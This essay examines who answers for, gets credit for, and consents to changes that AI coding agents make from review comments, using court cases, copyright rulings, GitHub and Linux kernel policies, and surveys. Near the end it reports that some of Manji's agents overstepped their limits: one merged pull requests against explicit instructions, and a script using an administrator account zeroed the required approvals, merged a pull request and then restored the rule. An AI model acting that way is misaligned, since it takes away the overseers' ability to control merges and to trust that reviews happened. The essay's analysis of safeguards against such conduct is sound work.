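In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a lawsuit over a hoverboard that allegedly caused a house fire, one of the family's lawyers put a draft into his firm's own AI platform and asked it to add case law. The resulting motions cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. In February 2025 the federal court in Wyoming fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. It also fined two colleagues $1,000 each for signing the motions without checking them.

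The two colleagues had not used the AI or asked for the false citations. The court still held them accountable because they had signed the filing, though it gave a heavier penalty to the lawyer who had used the AI. If a fourth lawyer had only commented that the draft needed more case law, Rule 11 would probably not have applied to her.

Carla's approval resembles those signatures, but no general rule gives a click on "Approve" the same legal meaning. Her employer could define that meaning in her job description or the project's rules. If it didn't, a court would have to work out what she had taken responsibility for checking.

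### Does steering make someone the copyright owner?

Copyright depends on who created the words, pictures or code, and a person can be liable for a work without having created any of it. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a computer scientist tried to register an image with his AI system as its author. The courts ruled against him, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) says it is settled that an AI cannot be the author, but still unclear how far a person can claim what an AI generates for them.

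In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that, with the systems then generally available, prompts alone don't give people enough control over the output to make them its authors. Repeating or revising the prompts doesn't change this. The Office compared it to rolling the dice again, which gives people more results to choose from but no more control over each one. Time and effort don't make someone an author either, because copyright protects creative expression, not hard work.

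One example in the report is a detailed prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. The system followed much of the prompt but filled in the cat's breed and pose and added an unrequested human hand. Ben's comment specified even less. It contributed the idea that the warning should appear less often, and copyright does not protect ideas. The Office left room to reconsider if future systems give people more control through prompts. An agent that reliably follows a reviewer's detailed corrections might strengthen the case for reconsidering.

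In the U.S. Copyright Office's view, a person can own the copyright in a creative arrangement of AI-generated material, or in the creative changes she makes to it, but picking one output from several is not enough by itself. An early example is *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated pictures. The Office protected its text and arrangement but not the pictures themselves, according to *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026).

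The most direct challenge to this view comes from Jason Allen, whose image *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He made it with the image generator Midjourney, using more than 600 prompts, and argues that this was no different from using a camera (Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*). He also edited the result by hand. The Copyright Office refused to register the image in 2023 because too much AI-generated material remained in it (Akin Gump's *United States Copyright Office Denies Copyright to Award-Winning Art (Again)*, 2023).

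Allen sued the following year. In January 2026 the Office asked the court to uphold its refusal, arguing that a person who refines or curates AI output must limit their copyright claim to their own contributions, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* (2026). *Allen v. Perlmutter* was still undecided when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared in July, and there seems to have been no ruling since.

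If the Office is right, Schwartz may own little of his physics paper's wording, because he steered the agent only with written prompts. He can still answer for the paper as its author.

If the agent wrote all the code for the dose warning and nobody creatively changed or arranged it, copyright might not let the company stop a competitor from copying the warning. Under the EU's new rules, the company would still have to compensate a patient harmed because the warning failed.

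## What credit is the commenter owed, and what consent?

Copyright doesn't protect Ben's idea that the warning should appear less often, but he could still deserve credit for it. In software, a public record of contributions can help someone find work. Credit can also do harm, because a name on a change may suggest that the person agreed with it.

### Whom the tools credit

GitHub already decides whom to credit for an agent's work. Each Copilot commit names the agent as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, which GitHub says makes it easier to identify who started the task. Release notes, which list the changes in a new version of a program, used to credit such pull requests to Copilot alone. Since June 2026 they have credited the person who asked for the pull request, "with @copilot", according to GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests*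 (2026). After a similar change, announced in GitHub's *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches*, a search for Ana's pull requests also finds the ones Copilot opened for her. GitHub describes the results as all the pull requests a user "is responsible for".

Under this rule, credit depends on who addressed the agent, even when the agent acted on someone else's idea. In the dose case, Ana would appear in both the commit and the release notes, and Ben would probably appear in neither, though Ana may have written only one line asking for a warning and Ben noticed a real problem with it. If Ben had begun his complaint with "@copilot", he might have become a co-author too, because GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes such a mention as a way to ask for changes. If Ana had replied to his complaint with "@copilot Address this comment", she would presumably have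 received the credit.

VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, made a different mistake by sometimes crediting an AI that had done nothing. In March 2026 it gained a setting, off by default, that adds the line "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits with AI-generated code. It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* reports that a product manager, Courtney Webster, then proposed turning it on for everyone. Dmitriy Vasyura of the VS Code team reviewed and merged her change on 16 April, without a release note.

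The new default credited Copilot for any involvement, even if it had only suggested a line completion. A bug also added the credit for people who had turned AI features off. VS Code added it after the programmer had finished the commit message, so she had no chance to delete it first. One developer discarded Copilot's draft message, wrote a new one, and still found Copilot listed as co-author.

Microsoft turned the setting off again after developers complained. One, quoted in Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs*, objected that "I could look like I use a not-company-approved AI". Vasyura said that he had approved the change, and he apologised for the lack of checks. He said that some customers expect such labels, and that the team had reversed the change because of the bug, not the complaints. He also confirmed that testing had caught the bug before the release. Vasyura had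 not proposed the change, but he answered for it in public because he had approved it, and Carla might have to do the same for the dose warning.

A default like this can also mislead people about a commenter. Suppose Ana had raised the threshold by hand after reading Ben's complaint. VS Code might have credited Copilot, which did nothing, and left out Ben, even though his complaint prompted the change. Anyone who later doubted the threshold might then look for an AI error that never happened.

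Tracking more precisely who wrote each line would not help Ben either, because he didn't write any. Kim and colleagues point out that most research on credit for AI-assisted work traces edits in the finished text or code, and so misses people who influenced what others decided to do. An agent can also obscure whose idea something was. Imteyaz and colleagues give the example of a team member who has an agent "clean up" shared notes. The agent may restructure the argument and shift credit for its main ideas. If Ana asked an agent to summarise all the comments before anyone acted on them, the team might never learn which point was Ben's.

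### What is a suggestion worth?

In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) asked 155 employees of a large technology company to imagine writing a document at work with a partner. For about half, the partner was a human colleague, and for the rest it was an AI system. For each of 18 contributions, participants chose how to divide the authorship, from taking all of it themselves (a score of −3) to giving it all to the partner (+3). An average between −2.5 and −1.5 meant the partner deserved an acknowledgment, and one between −1.5 and −0.5 meant secondary authorship.

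| What the partner did | Human colleague | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.15, acknowledgment | −2.74, no credit |
| Gave ideas or feedback when asked | −1.54, acknowledgment | −1.64, acknowledgment |
| Gave ideas or feedback without being asked | −1.61, acknowledgment | −1.37, secondary author |
| Added new ideas | −0.79, secondary author | −1.03, secondary author |
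| Wrote the full text on request | 2.70, sole author | 2.05, primary author |

Ben most resembles the colleague who gives feedback when asked, so these participants would probably have thanked him without calling him an author. If he had contributed an idea, such as showing the warning once per prescription, they might have considered him a secondary author. ICMJE's rules are stricter, since an idea alone is never enough for authorship.

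The line between thanks and authorship was not very firm, however. For feedback from a human colleague, solicited or not, the 95 per cent confidence intervals included −1.5, the boundary between acknowledgment and secondary authorship. Every participant in the survey also answered as the writer, who decides what to do with a suggestion, and none rated a colleague whose comment went to an AI agent. All the participants had used generative AI and almost a third worked on it, so their views may not be typical.

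Participants generally gave an AI less credit than a human for the same contribution. Some explained that a person has to start the work and answer for it, which would favour Ana over Ben. But one participant thought that if nobody reviews an AI's text before publication, the AI is the primary author, and a human who only suggested the topic deserves an acknowledgment. By that standard, GitHub gives Ana too much credit if all she did was ask for a warning.

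People don't always give the credit they believe is due. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), 30 people produced postcards from New York in four ways: writing the text themselves, editing up to 30 words of an AI's text, choosing one of three AI texts, and accepting an AI text they could not change. They then posted the cards on a website with a blank author field. People mostly felt that the AI-written cards belonged to the AI, but for each of the three AI methods, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author.

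In a second experiment, 96 people received two postcards written by an AI, but were told that a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written one of them. This time they picked the author from a list, and 71 credited the AI while 79 credited the human. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the list probably accounts for much of the increase. If so, adding a "prompted by a comment from" field to a commit form might get more commenters credited by reminding people of the option.

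A reminder won't help if people have a reason to keep quiet. One participant worried that readers would be offended to learn that the sender "couldn't be bothered" to write the card. *When No One Owns the Judgment* describes a more serious case in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists often hid using AI from colleagues because it might look like laziness or poor editing. A programmer who hides an agent's part in a change could hide the commenter's part too, since it is hard to explain what the agent did with Ben's complaint without mentioning the agent.

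Crediting a commenter also assumes that the comment reflects his own judgment. If an AI review tool had written the complaint and Ben had pasted it in, he might deserve no credit for it. According to *When No One Owns the Judgment*, a reviewer can still own a model's criticism if she has assessed it independently, agrees with it and can defend it. This seems a fair test for Ben too.

### Full blame and reduced credit

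Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that someone who uses generative AI can deserve full blame for a bad result but only reduced credit for a good one. Carelessness, which takes no effort, is enough for blame, whereas credit requires some effort, talent or sacrifice, and AI reduces how much of these a person needs. As people move from writing things to supervising machines that write them, "achievement gaps", good results that no person can claim as an achievement, may become more common. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) adds that if the argument is right, people who rely more on AI risk more blame and lose some of the praise they might have earned.

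Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested whether the public agrees, using 1,802 people in four countries. Each participant read one version of a story in which Robin produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. Depending on the version, Robin writes the post unaided, uses a standard language model, or uses one trained on Robin's own earlier writing, and the post turns out to be either very useful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants then rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

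The table compares the ratings for a standard model with those for no AI. It leaves out Singapore, where a programming error spoiled the comparison.

| | Change in credit | Change in blame |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | +11.4 |
| United States | −24.7 | +5.5 (not significant) |
| China | −11.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |

Robin received less credit for using a standard model in all three countries, but not significantly less blame in any of them. In Britain, using AI increased the blame. When the model was trained on Robin's own writing, credit was not significantly lower than for unaided work, perhaps because people counted the effort behind the earlier writing.

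So the public seems to share the intuition, at least about someone like Robin, who ordered the post, barely checked it and published it. The argument applies differently to Ben, who was not the operator or the approver, as Robin was.

The reason for reducing Robin's credit is that the AI saved Robin effort and skill. But it didn't save Ben any, because he had to notice the needless warnings himself and would have needed the same knowledge to complain to a human programmer. He should get as much credit for noticing them as if a colleague had made the change. He deserves no credit for choosing 150 mg, because he didn't choose it. The case for full blame doesn't apply to him either, because making a fair complaint isn't careless.

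Carla has more reason to worry. If she skims changes as Robin skimmed the post, she has little to complain about. But suppose she spends an hour checking a new threshold against medical sources and correctly approves it. By Porsdam Mann and colleagues' standard, her effort and skill have earned her credit. GitHub would record the same approval if she had glanced at the change for five seconds, so she is unlikely to get that credit, though her name would be easy to find if she made a mistake.

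Ben could still get more blame than he deserves, because people are more likely to look up his complaint after a missed overdose than when the warning works well. Their blaming the agent too may not help him. In an experiment in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), many mock jurors blamed an AI system for harm. When they could no longer assign fault to the AI, they often shifted the blame to the victim, the AI's user or both. Jurors who saw Ben as a user of the agent might shift blame to him too.

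A specific credit line could reduce this risk. "Ben reported too many warnings; the agent chose 150 mg" gives him credit for what he noticed and makes it harder to blame him for the number. A co-author line can't do this because it contains only a name.

Academic peer review is easier on commenters. Porsdam Mann and colleagues thank an anonymous reviewer for "very helpful and timely suggestions", which gives the reviewer some credit, and anonymity makes the reviewer hard to blame for the paper. But anonymous thanks won't help the reviewer find a job, and readers can't ask the reviewer what the suggestions were.

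### What would Ben be agreeing to?

If Ben knew in advance what might happen to his comment, he could write it more carefully or keep it to himself. A project could ask him to accept four things: that an agent may treat his comment as an order, that a tool may store it as a rule, that a company may train a model on it, and that his name may appear on the result. He could sensibly accept some of these and refuse others, so a single "I agree" button for all four would reveal little about what he wanted.

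Most reviewers could easily accept that a comment may act as an order, since they comment in the hope that something will change. But Ben may not expect the code to change before any person has considered whether he is right. Someone who types "@copilot" has a fair idea that this could happen, though she may not know everything that follows. For example, in October 2025 Copilot began requesting a review of the result from whoever had mentioned it on an existing pull request (GitHub, 2025), so a quick remark could create more work for the person who made it.

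If Ben doesn't mention the agent, he hasn't agreed to instruct it, but a colleague can still pass his comment on. Letting him veto this would be excessive, because he offered the comment for his colleagues to use. A notice that an agent may act on comments would probably be enough. If he had seen one, he might have added "but don't change the dose limit." Reading the notice would not make him accountable for the new threshold, because he would not have agreed to answer for it.

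Storing the comment as a rule requires more consent from the commenter, because he complained about one warning and a stored rule could affect others. He can't sensibly agree to the rule in advance, because he doesn't know how the tool will word it. "This warning fires too often" might become "Prefer higher thresholds for warnings", which he would probably reject. It would make more sense to show him the rule once it exists and let him correct it.

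### Who can refuse to train a model?

Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has used "interaction data" from people with Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ plans to train its models, unless they opt out. GitHub says this can include what people send to Copilot, the output they accept or modify, the comments and documentation they write, and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The policy does not cover the Business and Enterprise plans that organisations buy. heise's *Only with opt-out* reports that it also exempts students and teachers who get the Pro plan free. GitHub may share the data with its affiliates, including Microsoft, but not with other companies that provide models.

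People can opt out in their privacy settings, and anyone who had already refused an earlier form of data collection remains opted out. But according to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), opting out stops collection only "from that point forward". Users can separately ask GitHub to delete personal data, but GitHub does not promise in the announcement to undo past training.

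In Britain and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), GitHub's stated legal basis for developing AI is a "legitimate interest", not consent. The company doesn't need to ask first unless people's rights override its interests, though people can object afterwards. Someone who never opens the settings page hasn't agreed to the training in any ordinary sense.

These terms give the choice to the Copilot user, who may not have written the comment. Suppose Ben has opted out, but Ana has a personal Pro plan and hasn't. When her agent reads his complaint, his words become part of her session. GitHub excludes issues, discussions and private repositories "at rest" from the programme, but it may train on private code that Copilot processes while someone is using it. The announcements don't address comments by other people, so it's unclear whether Ben's setting or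 Ana's would apply to his words. A reviewer who has never used Copilot could be in the same position.

Anthropic is introducing a similar policy of training on users' chats and coding sessions unless they opt out, according to a summary on the news aggregator Feedbagel (*GitHub Updates Copilot Data Usage Policy*). The same problem could arise if a user's coding session includes a colleague's comments.

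Ben might reasonably care less about training than about the other uses, since one comment among millions will hardly affect a model. He might still object if his comment contained confidential information about a patient or an unreleased product. Neither his own opt-out nor a notice on the pull request would clearly protect him, so he would have to leave the information out.

### Permission to use a name

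ICMJE advises editors to require written permission from anyone thanked in a paper, because readers may think that person endorses the data and conclusions. "Ben reviewed the dose warning" would carry that risk. It is true of the first draft, but a pharmacist could think he had checked the 150 mg threshold. If someone asked Ben for permission and showed him the new version, he could object to the wording and might also notice the mistake.

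The developers who complained about VS Code similarly feared that an unwanted credit would make people think they had used a forbidden tool. In both cases, a statement about who helped, true or false, can lead people to draw other conclusions about the person named. That person is best placed to see the problem.

But a requirement for permission shouldn't let people hide their influence. If Monsanto's scientists could have kept their part in the glyphosate review secret by refusing to be named, the rule would have protected ghost authors. Ben should be able to keep his name out of the credits, where it might look like approval, but not erase the record that his comment came before the change.

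### Uncredited reviews in science

Scientists have long used junior colleagues' review comments without naming them. A journal invites a professor to review a manuscript, a student or postdoctoral researcher writes the report, and the professor submits it under her own name. In *Co-reviewing and ghostwriting by early-career researchers in the peer review of manuscripts*, McDowell, Knutsen and colleagues (2019) searched the literature and found no earlier research article on this kind of ghostwriting. They then surveyed 498 researchers, mostly early in their careers.

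About three quarters of survey respondents had contributed to a review that someone else had been invited to write, and roughly half had done so without the journal learning their names. Yet 81 per cent thought such ghostwriting was unethical. They didn't object to helping, since 95 per cent considered joint reviewing good training. The figures may not represent all scientists, because the survey sought out early-career researchers and people chose whether to answer it.

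Seventy-three per cent of participants suspected that names were left off reviews partly because journals had no box for them. But among people who had ghostwritten a review and discussed this with their supervisor, only 4 per cent reported being given a practical reason of this kind. The true figure may be higher, because the question didn't offer that answer and people had to write it in. Supervisors more often said that reviews don't have co-authors, that the contribution was too small, or that the journal had not given permission to share the manuscript. In the last case, naming the junior reviewer would have revealed that the supervisor had broken the rules.

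This suggests that a better form may not solve the credit problem. Draxler and colleagues' list of authors seems to have helped people who had nothing to lose by being honest. A programmer who used an agent against company policy has a reason to hide it, and might leave both the agent and Ben out of the commit message no matter how many boxes the form has.

The most common explanation was that nobody had raised the matter. Among people who knew their names had been withheld, 73 per cent had never discussed it with their supervisor. Some supervisors had apparently forgotten. Ana could easily forget to credit Ben in the same way, particularly if the agent writes the commit message.

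A missing name can also conceal a conflict of interest. A journal can't check whether a reviewer competes with the authors if it doesn't know she took part. Naming a commenter who has a product to sell matters to everyone who uses the work, whereas crediting Ben matters mostly to him.

### If the employer requires the tool

All of this assumes that a reviewer can say no. McDowell and colleagues warn that junior researchers may not feel free to refuse to write a supervisor's review, even if they think doing so is unethical. One participant said the work was "apparently" part of the job description, and another said "you don't want to piss off the boss." Many junior researchers depend on a supervisor for references, and some for their right to stay in the country. An employee whose company requires them to use an AI agent may feel similar pressure to accept a consent form.

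Employers often decide for their staff whether review comments can be used for training. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* approves Copilot for the university's code only through university-managed Business and Enterprise plans. Staff may not use a personal plan unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval. This protects their comments from GitHub's training programme more reliably than asking each person to opt out. Reviewers benefit from the lack of individual choice here, because a colleague who forgot to opt out could otherwise expose everyone's comments.

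The objection is therefore strongest against using consent to justify whatever the employer wants, but it doesn't mean the employer needs everyone's consent for everything. A company can normally decide how its staff review code, and it would be odd if Ben could forbid the agent to read a comment he was paid to write. But even if he can't refuse, he needs to know that the agent will read it, because he can then write "ask a pharmacist before changing the number."

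Ben's employer can reasonably require an accurate internal record of who commented. But before using his name to tell customers that he stands behind the 150 mg threshold, it should get his real agreement, because the statement is about what he believes. He can't agree freely if he would lose his job for refusing.

Volunteers on open-source projects are generally freer to refuse, since they can stop reviewing. But Ben might care about the project and have nowhere else to contribute to it. Asking him to leave if he doesn't want his comments to train a model would be harsh when the project could use a plan that excludes training.

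An employer might also try to use a consent form against the person who signed it. After the missed warning, it could point out that Ben had clicked a box accepting that his comments might act as instructions. The click would show that he knew the agent might change something, but not that he expected a higher dose limit. If he had no real choice about clicking, it would also be unfair to say he had accepted the blame for that higher limit.

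## Which rules would keep someone answerable?

The pharmacy needs someone it can ask about the 150 mg threshold, who has agreed to answer for the number and knows enough about it to do so. Ben's click on a consent form would not give the pharmacy that person. Software projects have written several rules meant to ensure there is one, but few people have tested whether the rules work.

### One person signs for everything

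Developers submit changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, as "patches", mostly by email. Each patch has a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only humans can legally certify what it stands for. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, add her own sign-off and take full responsibility.

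The sign-off itself covers less than that. It refers to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that the submitter wrote the code or otherwise has the right to submit it. The certificate doesn't cover whether the code works. Responsibility for that comes from the AI guidance and from the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, which expects people to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, the maintainers, who decide what goes into each part of the kernel, may reject their patches without detailed review.

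In the dose case, the agent opened the pull request and nobody presented the code as their own. The kernel's rule would have required Ana to sign off on the first draft before Ben saw it, and again on the version with the 150 mg threshold, because each new version of a patch needs a sign-off. The pharmacy would then know whom to ask about the threshold, and Ana couldn't excuse herself by saying the agent chose it. The rule wouldn't guarantee that she had looked up the dose.

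The kernel's guidelines also allow reviewers to steer an AI. One response they list for maintainers is to suggest a better prompt instead of specific code changes. This is less risky than Ben's comment because a person decides whether to use the prompt, then reads and signs the output before it becomes the next version.

Reviewers have their own line, "Reviewed-by". Under the kernel's guide to submitting patches, a reviewer who offers it states that she has done a technical review, has told the submitter about any problems and is satisfied with the response. She also states that she believes the patch is worthwhile and knows of no problem serious enough to keep it out, but she does not guarantee that the patch will work as intended. Ben could not honestly have offered this line if he complained about the first draft and never looked at the second. If Carla had reviewed the change properly,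 she could have offered it without promising that 150 mg was safe.

GitHub's "Approve" button has no such statement, so people can mean different things by it. Manji recommends that teams write down what an approval asserts. At his company, for example, one engineer's approvals did not mean that the engineer had read every line. That may be a reasonable standard for most code, but a pharmacy would want to know whether it also applied to dose limits.

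People can also stop thinking about a signature if they have to give it too often. Manji's company used a GitHub setting that cancels an approval when the code changes. In under three weeks it cancelled 106 approvals, affecting a quarter of the pull requests, and in 29 cases the only reason was that someone had updated the branch from the main version. One engineer said approving an unchanged pull request again took "close to zero" effort. The setting is still worth having, since without it an agent could change a dose limit after Carla had approved it. But a team that asks for dozens of signatures a week shouldn't expect people to think much about each one.

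### The tag that few people added

The kernel project also asked contributors to disclose AI help with an "Assisted-by" tag, which originally gave the model's name and version. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for including these details in a message to the project's mailing list (Corbet, 2026). Developers could find commits that might be affected if a copyright ruling went against a particular model, or if a model turned out to be prone to certain security flaws. He did not know whether the details would ever prove useful for either purpose.

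In July 2026 the developer Christian Brauner proposed replacing the model's name with "LLM", for large language model. Brauner (2026) wrote in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* that the existing rule gave proprietary software companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. Corbet (2026) wrote in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* that he was nervous about applying the change without a consensus, and that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags from patches.

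Some developers cared more about what the model had done. Konstantin Ryabitsev had taught his agent to add a few words to the tag, such as "design, codegen, tests". Another suggestion, which Brauner (2026) quoted in a reply, was a range of labels, from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Brauner preferred to drop the general rule and let each part of the kernel set its own.

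Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, at first opposed removing the requirement because the tag was already useful for many patches in his areas, according to a message quoted in the thread *Remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. By October he had changed his mind. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10 per cent of 18,533 recent commits had the tag, though developers were believed to use AI far more widely. Many contributors didn't know about the requirement and others left the tag out on purpose, so maintainers could infer almost nothing from a missing tag.

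*Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that the maintainers had decided to drop the requirement by mid-October, although Linuxiac noted a day later that the change had not yet been merged. At least one published copy of the kernel's guidance now includes the change, while another still includes a request for the simplified tag. Both include the duty to take full responsibility. According to an LWN article quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how a patch came about, but contributors are to explain this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches.

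LPAR, a personal blog, objects that nobody will be able to tell whether AI-generated code caused a defect. That is a loss, but probably a small one, because the tag covered a whole commit rather than particular lines, and its absence from the other 90 per cent of commits didn't mean that people had written them without AI.

People had reasons to leave the tag out. The kernel's guidelines let maintainers reject AI-generated patches or review them at a lower priority, so a contributor who disclosed AI use could wait longer than one who didn't. *When No One Owns the Judgment* regards concealment as a reasonable response when disclosure makes people lose credit, and recommends ways to disclose AI help without immediate sanction. That is hard to reconcile with extra scrutiny for AI-generated code, which maintainers may have good reason to want. Reviewers could keep the scrutiny without discouraging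 disclosure by basing it on what a change affects. A new dose limit would then get a careful check whether a person or an agent wrote it, so Ana would gain nothing by hiding the agent.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks developers should understand what they are doing, whichever tools they use. This fits the sign-off rule better than the tag. A maintainer can test whether someone understands a patch by asking about it, but she can't easily find out whether an AI wrote it. Even a truthful "Assisted-by: LLM" tag on the dose warning would not have shown who chose 150 mg or who would defend it.

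### Can a commenter approve the result?

A sign-off makes someone answerable for a change. GitHub's limit on approval adds a second person. GitHub tells whoever Copilot asks for a review that "your approval of a Copilot pull request won't count toward the required number", which clearly applies to Ana.

It is less clear whether the rule applies to someone who only asked for changes. GitHub says in the same guidance that people can request changes by mentioning @copilot in a comment, but doesn't specify whether a reviewer who does this can still give an approval that counts. Since Copilot may then ask that reviewer to look at the result, "your approval" could include hers. But if the rule covers only the person who asked for the pull request, Ben could write "@copilot Raise the threshold to 150 mg" and then give the new version the one approval the project needs.

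That would defeat the purpose of an independent review, because Ben would only be checking whether the agent had followed his instructions. Manji mentions another GitHub setting that requires approval from someone other than the person who last pushed code. It probably wouldn't stop Ben from approving the code either, because the agent would have pushed it.

A rule that disqualified everyone whose comments the agent acted on could leave nobody to approve its work. Ana assigned the task and Ben complained about the warning. If Carla asked for a clearer label, their three-person team would have no reviewers left. People might also stop commenting to keep their vote, and then nobody would point out mistakes, which may include the original 100 mg warning.

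A narrower rule would be enough in most cases. If a reviewer asks for a specific substantive change, someone else has to check that change, but the reviewer can still approve the rest. GitHub doesn't let reviewers approve part of a pull request, but a team could keep all its dose limits in one file, make two pharmacists its code owners and require a code owner's approval for any change to it. Carla could then ask for a clearer label and approve the pull request herself, but a change to the threshold would also need a pharmacist's approval. This would take some of a pharmacist's time, but only when a dose limit changes.

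### Give agents their own accounts

None of these limits works if an agent can approve changes through a person's account, as happened at Manji's company. He proposes giving each agent its own identity and counting only people's approvals. Separate accounts wouldn't be enough, because a GitHub account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. The team would therefore list only people as code owners and require a code owner's approval. Agents could still write code, comment on it and merge it once a person had approved, but only people could change the rules that protect the main version.

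Manji's experience suggests that telling agents not to approve or merge anything without permission isn't reliable. He explicitly told one research agent to take no action, and it merged two pull requests. Over about two and a half weeks, he recorded 45 corrections to his agents' behaviour as standing rules. A technical control fully enforced only three of them, and 35 existed only as text that a later session might not read. Because the agents used an administrator's account, they could also change the review rule. On 29 September, a script reduced the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later.

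Manji also wants a record of who made each decision, entered through a channel the agent cannot use. If the agent could write "Adam approved this", the record would be only as reliable as the agent. An approval from an account that no agent can use would be better evidence that a person made the decision.

These proposals are sensible but mostly untested. During the study, Manji's company used only one of the eight items on his checklist, a rule about which test result its merging tools should read. Agents were still using his account three days after the study ended, though he planned to change this before the company's audit. He cites one other project that found the same problem and gave its agent a separate identity in October 2026.

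Since September 2026, GitHub's Copilot reviewer has been able to submit approvals that count towards a project's required number, according to Manji. Anthropic's review agents, by contrast, comment on nearly all of the company's internal pull requests but don't approve them. A team that wants every approval to come from a person therefore can't rely on a general requirement for "one approval".

### Asking people to explain themselves

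Carla could follow every rule about accounts and still not know why the threshold was 150 mg. *When No One Owns the Judgment*, a position paper by Hengzhi Ye of Peking University, recommends "judgment ownership checkpoints" for this problem. An institution would choose the most important decisions in advance. For each, someone must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the outcome, respond to challenges and take responsibility for corrections. In peer review, the checkpoints might cover a paper's novelty, its weaknesses and the final recommendation. A reviewer could use AI to polish the rest without accounting for every sentence.

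Ye contrasts this with rules that rely on detecting AI use. In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML offered its reviewers two sets of rules, one that banned language models and one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. It used hidden prompts to look for violations of the ban, then rejected hundreds of submissions linked to reviews that appeared to break it. ICML had reason to enforce the ban, since these reviewers were apparently subject to it. But detection can't distinguish a reviewer who borrowed a model's phrasing from one who submitted criticism she couldn't defend.

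Checkpoints also require less monitoring of staff. An employer could keep every prompt and draft to work out who influenced a decision, but Ye warns that the employer could also use them for surveillance or to judge who had worked hard enough. People might then switch to private tools that leave no record, and the employer would know less than before. A checkpoint needs only a person's answer about one decision. Session logs are still useful after an accident, so an employer could keep them but restrict who may open them and for what purpose.

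The paper illustrates its argument with two cases but doesn't test the checkpoints. A conference could apply the same idea by requiring every submission to include a video of an author explaining the work, while still letting authors use AI.

A video is harder to fake than a signature, and it puts most of the work on the author. But an author can rehearse a script that an AI wrote, and a viewer can't interrupt with a question. If a conference received 1,000 submissions, each with a five-minute video, reviewers would also need more than 80 hours in total to watch every video once. To find out whether the videos worked, the organisers could question some authors whose papers were accepted.

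For code, a short conversation would probably work better than a video. Before the merge, a pharmacist could ask Carla, "Why 150 and not 120?" If Carla had only checked that the program ran, she would have no answer, and someone would look up the dose. Manji's two engineers found review most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or extreme values. One ran a test five times and it failed three times, although the project's automated check had passed. A medical reference would serve the same purpose for the dose warning.

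### What projects require and what reviewers want

Most popular GitHub projects had no AI policy when researchers looked. According to Rahman and colleagues, Hora and Robbes found policies in 118 of the 1,000 repositories with the most stars. Of those policies, 78 per cent allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74 per cent required human involvement and 51 per cent required contributors to disclose their use of AI. So only about 60 of the 1,000 projects required disclosure. A later analysis of 281 policies found much the same pattern.

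Another study that Rahman and colleagues cite found that projects with explicit policies had more disclosure and richer discussion during review. The policies may have caused this, but projects that write a policy probably already pay more attention to review.

Reviewers often apply their own conditions, whether or not the project has a policy. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners about what they require before they start a detailed review of an AI-authored pull request, and what makes them postpone or skip that review. People could choose several answers.

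| Before starting a review | Share |
|---|---|
| Automated checks or tests must pass first | 66.5% |
| The description or purpose must be clear | 56.9% |
| There must be evidence that a known person will maintain the code | 41.8% |
| There must be an explicit statement of ownership | 32.2% |
| Same criteria whoever wrote the code | 19.2% |

| Reasons to postpone or skip a review | Share |
|---|---|
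| A vague or generic AI-written description | 64.9% |
| A very large change that nobody has divided up | 51.0% |
| Missing tests although the program's behaviour changes | 51.0% |
| A contributor who hasn't responded to earlier comments | 33.9% |

Passing tests was the most popular condition, but it would not have helped with the dose warning. A program that warns above 150 mg can pass every test if the tests use the same limit. Many of the reviewers seem to understand this. If a change was meant to leave the program's behaviour the same and had passed its automated checks, 52 per cent would accept a human-written version without further explanation, but only 20 per cent would accept an AI-written one. Part of the gap may come from the survey itself, because the question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently.

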